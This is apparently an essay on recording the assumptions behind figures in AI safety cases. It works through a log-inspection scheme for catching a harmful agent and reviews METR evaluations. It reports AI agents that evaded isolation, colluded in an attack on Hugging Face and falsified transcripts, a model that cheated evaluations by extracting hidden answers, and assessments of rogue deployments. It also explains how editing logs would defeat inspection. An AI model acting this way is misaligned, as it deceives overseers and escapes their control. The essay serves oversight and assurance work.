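| Hit rate, 80% | Measured rate | 80 of 100 planted actions | 70.8% to 87.3%, at 95% confidence | Real harmful actions are as easy to recognise as planted ones, and misses are independent | 20 August 2026 | A much lower hit rate on new planted actions or known incidents |
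| Complete logs | Assumption | Design documents for the logging software | None | The agent cannot edit the logs or act outside them | 1 September 2026 | An action in the network's own records that is missing from the logs |
| 50 harmful actions in a bad month | Stated judgement | Security engineer | 10 to 100, her own range | The agent keeps its present duties and access | 3 September 2026 | Very different numbers in real cases of misuse |

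The limits of 435 and 565 are a matter of arithmetic. A working generator would breach them in fewer than one month in 300.

There is no calibrated judgement in this table, because nobody has scored the engineer's earlier estimates.

### Writing the claim as a conditional statement

The inspection rate and the hit rate together give the chance of discovering at least one harmful action, by the formula for random inspection with an imperfect detector. With the hit rate at the bottom of its interval, the company can make this claim:

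*If the logs are complete, the agent cannot foresee or influence the draw, misses are independent, and the hit rate on real harmful actions is at least 70.8%, then a month with 84 or more harmful actions has at least a 95% chance of producing a discovery.*

This is a conditional guarantee. It takes the number of harmful actions as a condition, so it does not depend on the engineer's guess. After a month without a discovery, the company can infer that there were fewer than 84 harmful actions. The inspection has at most a 5% chance of error, and the lower limit on the hit rate has at most a 2.5% chance. Together these add up to at most 7.5%, so the company can have at least 92.5% confidence in the inference, provided that the other conditions hold and planted actions are a fair test.

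The guess affects whether the guarantee is good enough. With 50 harmful actions and the cautious hit rate, the chance of a discovery is 83%, so the company would miss about one such month in six. To raise the chance to 95%, it would have to inspect 8.2% of actions. If a bad month meant only 10 harmful actions, the company would have to inspect 37% for the same chance. A manager who thinks this too expensive can see that the expense depends on one person's guess and ask her for her reasons.

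### What one percentage hides

Suppose the manager wants a single number instead. She estimates a 90% chance that the logs are complete and assumes that incomplete logs would contain none of the harmful actions. With 50 harmful actions and a hit rate of 80%, the chance of a discovery is 87% if the logs are complete. She multiplies 87% by 90% to get 78%, and reports that the oversight system has a 78% chance of catching a misbehaving agent.

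A system with perfect logs and a hit rate of 60% would also score 78%, but it would need a different repair. If the company inspected 20% of actions instead of 5%, its score would rise to 99.8%. The score of the manager's system would stop at 90%, because more inspection doesn't fix missing records.

The single figure also doesn't show which input matters most. Varying the hit rate over its whole confidence interval changes the result only from 75% to 80%, while varying the number of harmful actions over the engineer's range changes it from 30% to 88%. A reader who knew only that the company had tested its reviewers on 100 planted actions might think the 78% was well supported, although most of the uncertainty comes from the engineer's unchecked guess.

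If the manager needs a probability for a decision and believes all her inputs, she can multiply them and put the product at the end of the record. But if she publishes only the product, readers who disagree with her 90% for the logs cannot replace it with their own figure.

### When an assumption fails

In July 2026, AI agents in a security evaluation at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI afterwards. According to its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

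Other figures may depend on the assumption that agents are isolated, which is easy to take for granted because it looks like a fact about the computer system. Anyone who treats a thousand isolated agents as a thousand independent trials has to reconsider if the agents become able to share what they learn, because one agent's discovery can then change the behaviour of all the others.

The investigation is also relevant to the assumption that logs are complete. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, always on a small scale. That figure depends on data that lacked some of the agents' communication. It also depends on AI agents that the investigators describe as often unreliable, but relied on heavily to read the large volume of material.

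In the invented company, the effect of such falsification would depend on which records the agent changed. If 7% of harmful actions were missing from the logs at random, the 84 in the guarantee would rise only to 90. But an agent that edits its own records is unlikely to choose them at random. If it removed every harmful action from the logs, the reviewers would find none, no matter how many records they inspected.

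If the company had a record for each figure, it would know what to withdraw. The generator still selects 5% of the logged actions, and the reviewers still recognise about 80% of the planted ones. But the company would have to withdraw the guarantee until someone had compared the logs with records that the agent can't access.

### Time horizons that depend on a scoring rule

METR's main measure of what AI models can do is the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators counted cheating, such as extracting hidden information about the expected answer. They detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model they had tested with the same software.

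| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The interval of 5 to 40 hours in the top row assumes a particular scoring rule, and a different rule moves the estimate far outside it. A reader who saw only that row might conclude that the true figure almost certainly lies within the interval. METR published all three results and does not consider any of them a robust measurement.

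The rule mattered much less for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR put its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, or 3 hours 50 minutes with cheating counted as success. So a condition that an evaluator could once have left in a footnote now changes the result by a factor of more than 20. Kaur makes the same point about harm rates, which can change with the test procedure, the scoring rule, the threat testers have in mind and the way they sample, even when the model stays the same.

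METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is reasonable, but it is a stated judgement that the hours in the table don't support by themselves. The entry for its source should mention that OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change any conclusions.

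### Assurances and verbal ratings

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max comes close to the kind of record described above. It lists METR's key assumptions in a table beside OpenAI's assurances. For example, METR assumed that training had not encouraged the model to hide relevant information, and OpenAI stated that there had been no direct training pressure to conceal misaligned reasoning. METR says it did not verify these assurances and treated them as true for the assessment.

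Readers can therefore see what the conclusion depends on and whose assurances support it. These assurances have some value as evidence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that OpenAI's answers to a similar checklist about GPT-5 made METR more confident that its own results were not misleading. But a developer can only vouch for what it knows, and it has an interest in the outcome. The table would be more useful if it had a column listing what would show each assurance to be wrong. For example, if users got a much higher score soon after release, that might show that OpenAI had not shared every technique known to improve the model's performance drastically.

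The same evaluation contains a dated, numerical forecast that is hard to score because the measurement depends on a disputed rule about cheating. METR projected a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026, provided no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power broke the trend. It judged the risk of an AI takeover from models on that trend to be "very low". GPT-5.6 Sol came two months after that date. Its horizon was below 13 hours under METR's standard rule, but about 20 times the projected limit when cheating was counted as success.

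Verbal ratings are even harder to check. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents inside four companies could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

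METR dated this conclusion to the four weeks from 16 February and warned that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It also disclosed that companies could withdraw from the exercise without public notice, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central. These details are good entries for date and source, but "plausibly" is a poor entry for the estimate because it could mean 10% or 60%. Readers may disagree about its meaning as much as officials once did about a "fair chance" of success at the Bay of Pigs. A rough range labelled "stated judgement" would be more informative without implying greater accuracy.

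### What the European code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to justify accepting a model's risks and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary it provides under the code, OpenAI commits to documenting both. The description of those conditions matches the last entry in the record, which states what would show a figure to be wrong, but it applies to the whole justification rather than to a single figure.

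OpenAI also acknowledges the limits of its tests and interprets their results cautiously. It treats the result of a single effort to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may find better methods later. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold only because it couldn't rule this out.

The decision on whether a model has reached a threshold is less transparent. OpenAI describes it as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Some judgement is unavoidable, since no formula can weigh a test score against a visiting expert's worries. But if OpenAI publishes only its verdict, outsiders cannot tell whether it rests mainly on measurements or on opinion. A list of the main inputs, each labelled with its kind and conditions, would show them this, and OpenAI would not have to reduce the decision to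 a formula.

### Do labels do more harm than good?

Records take time to write and read, and a large safety case may contain hundreds of figures. People who must fill in six boxes for each figure will start copying entries from the previous safety case. Under JCGM's guide, laboratories need only enough rigour to satisfy the recipient, with a sensible balance between effort and outcome. A safety team could likewise keep full records only for figures that could change the decision, and label each of the others with one word: "assumption", "judgement" or "guarantee".

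Senior managers may not read the records. Barrett and colleagues point out that executives who decide on deployment may have little technical background, and they recommend showing confidence visually where possible. A diagram of the argument could use one colour for assumptions and another for measured rates, with the full records available for reference.

A more serious worry is that readers will dismiss any figure labelled "judgement", which would often be a mistake. If an alarm has no misses in five trials, its measured miss rate is zero, but the upper limit at 95% confidence is 45%. An engineer who has maintained similar alarms for twenty years probably knows more about the miss rate than those trials show. If readers always prefer measured rates, developers will also have a reason to run small, easy tests to get the preferred label.

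The psychologist Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested how much stating uncertainty reduces trust. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, people read facts with or without a statement of uncertainty. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words rather than numbers. The participants were members of the public reading about subjects like immigration and global warming, so a safety board under pressure to approve a system might react differently.

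It would help to explain that these labels don't rank claims by how much trust they deserve, because a conditional guarantee whose conditions nobody has checked can deserve less trust than an experienced engineer's opinion.
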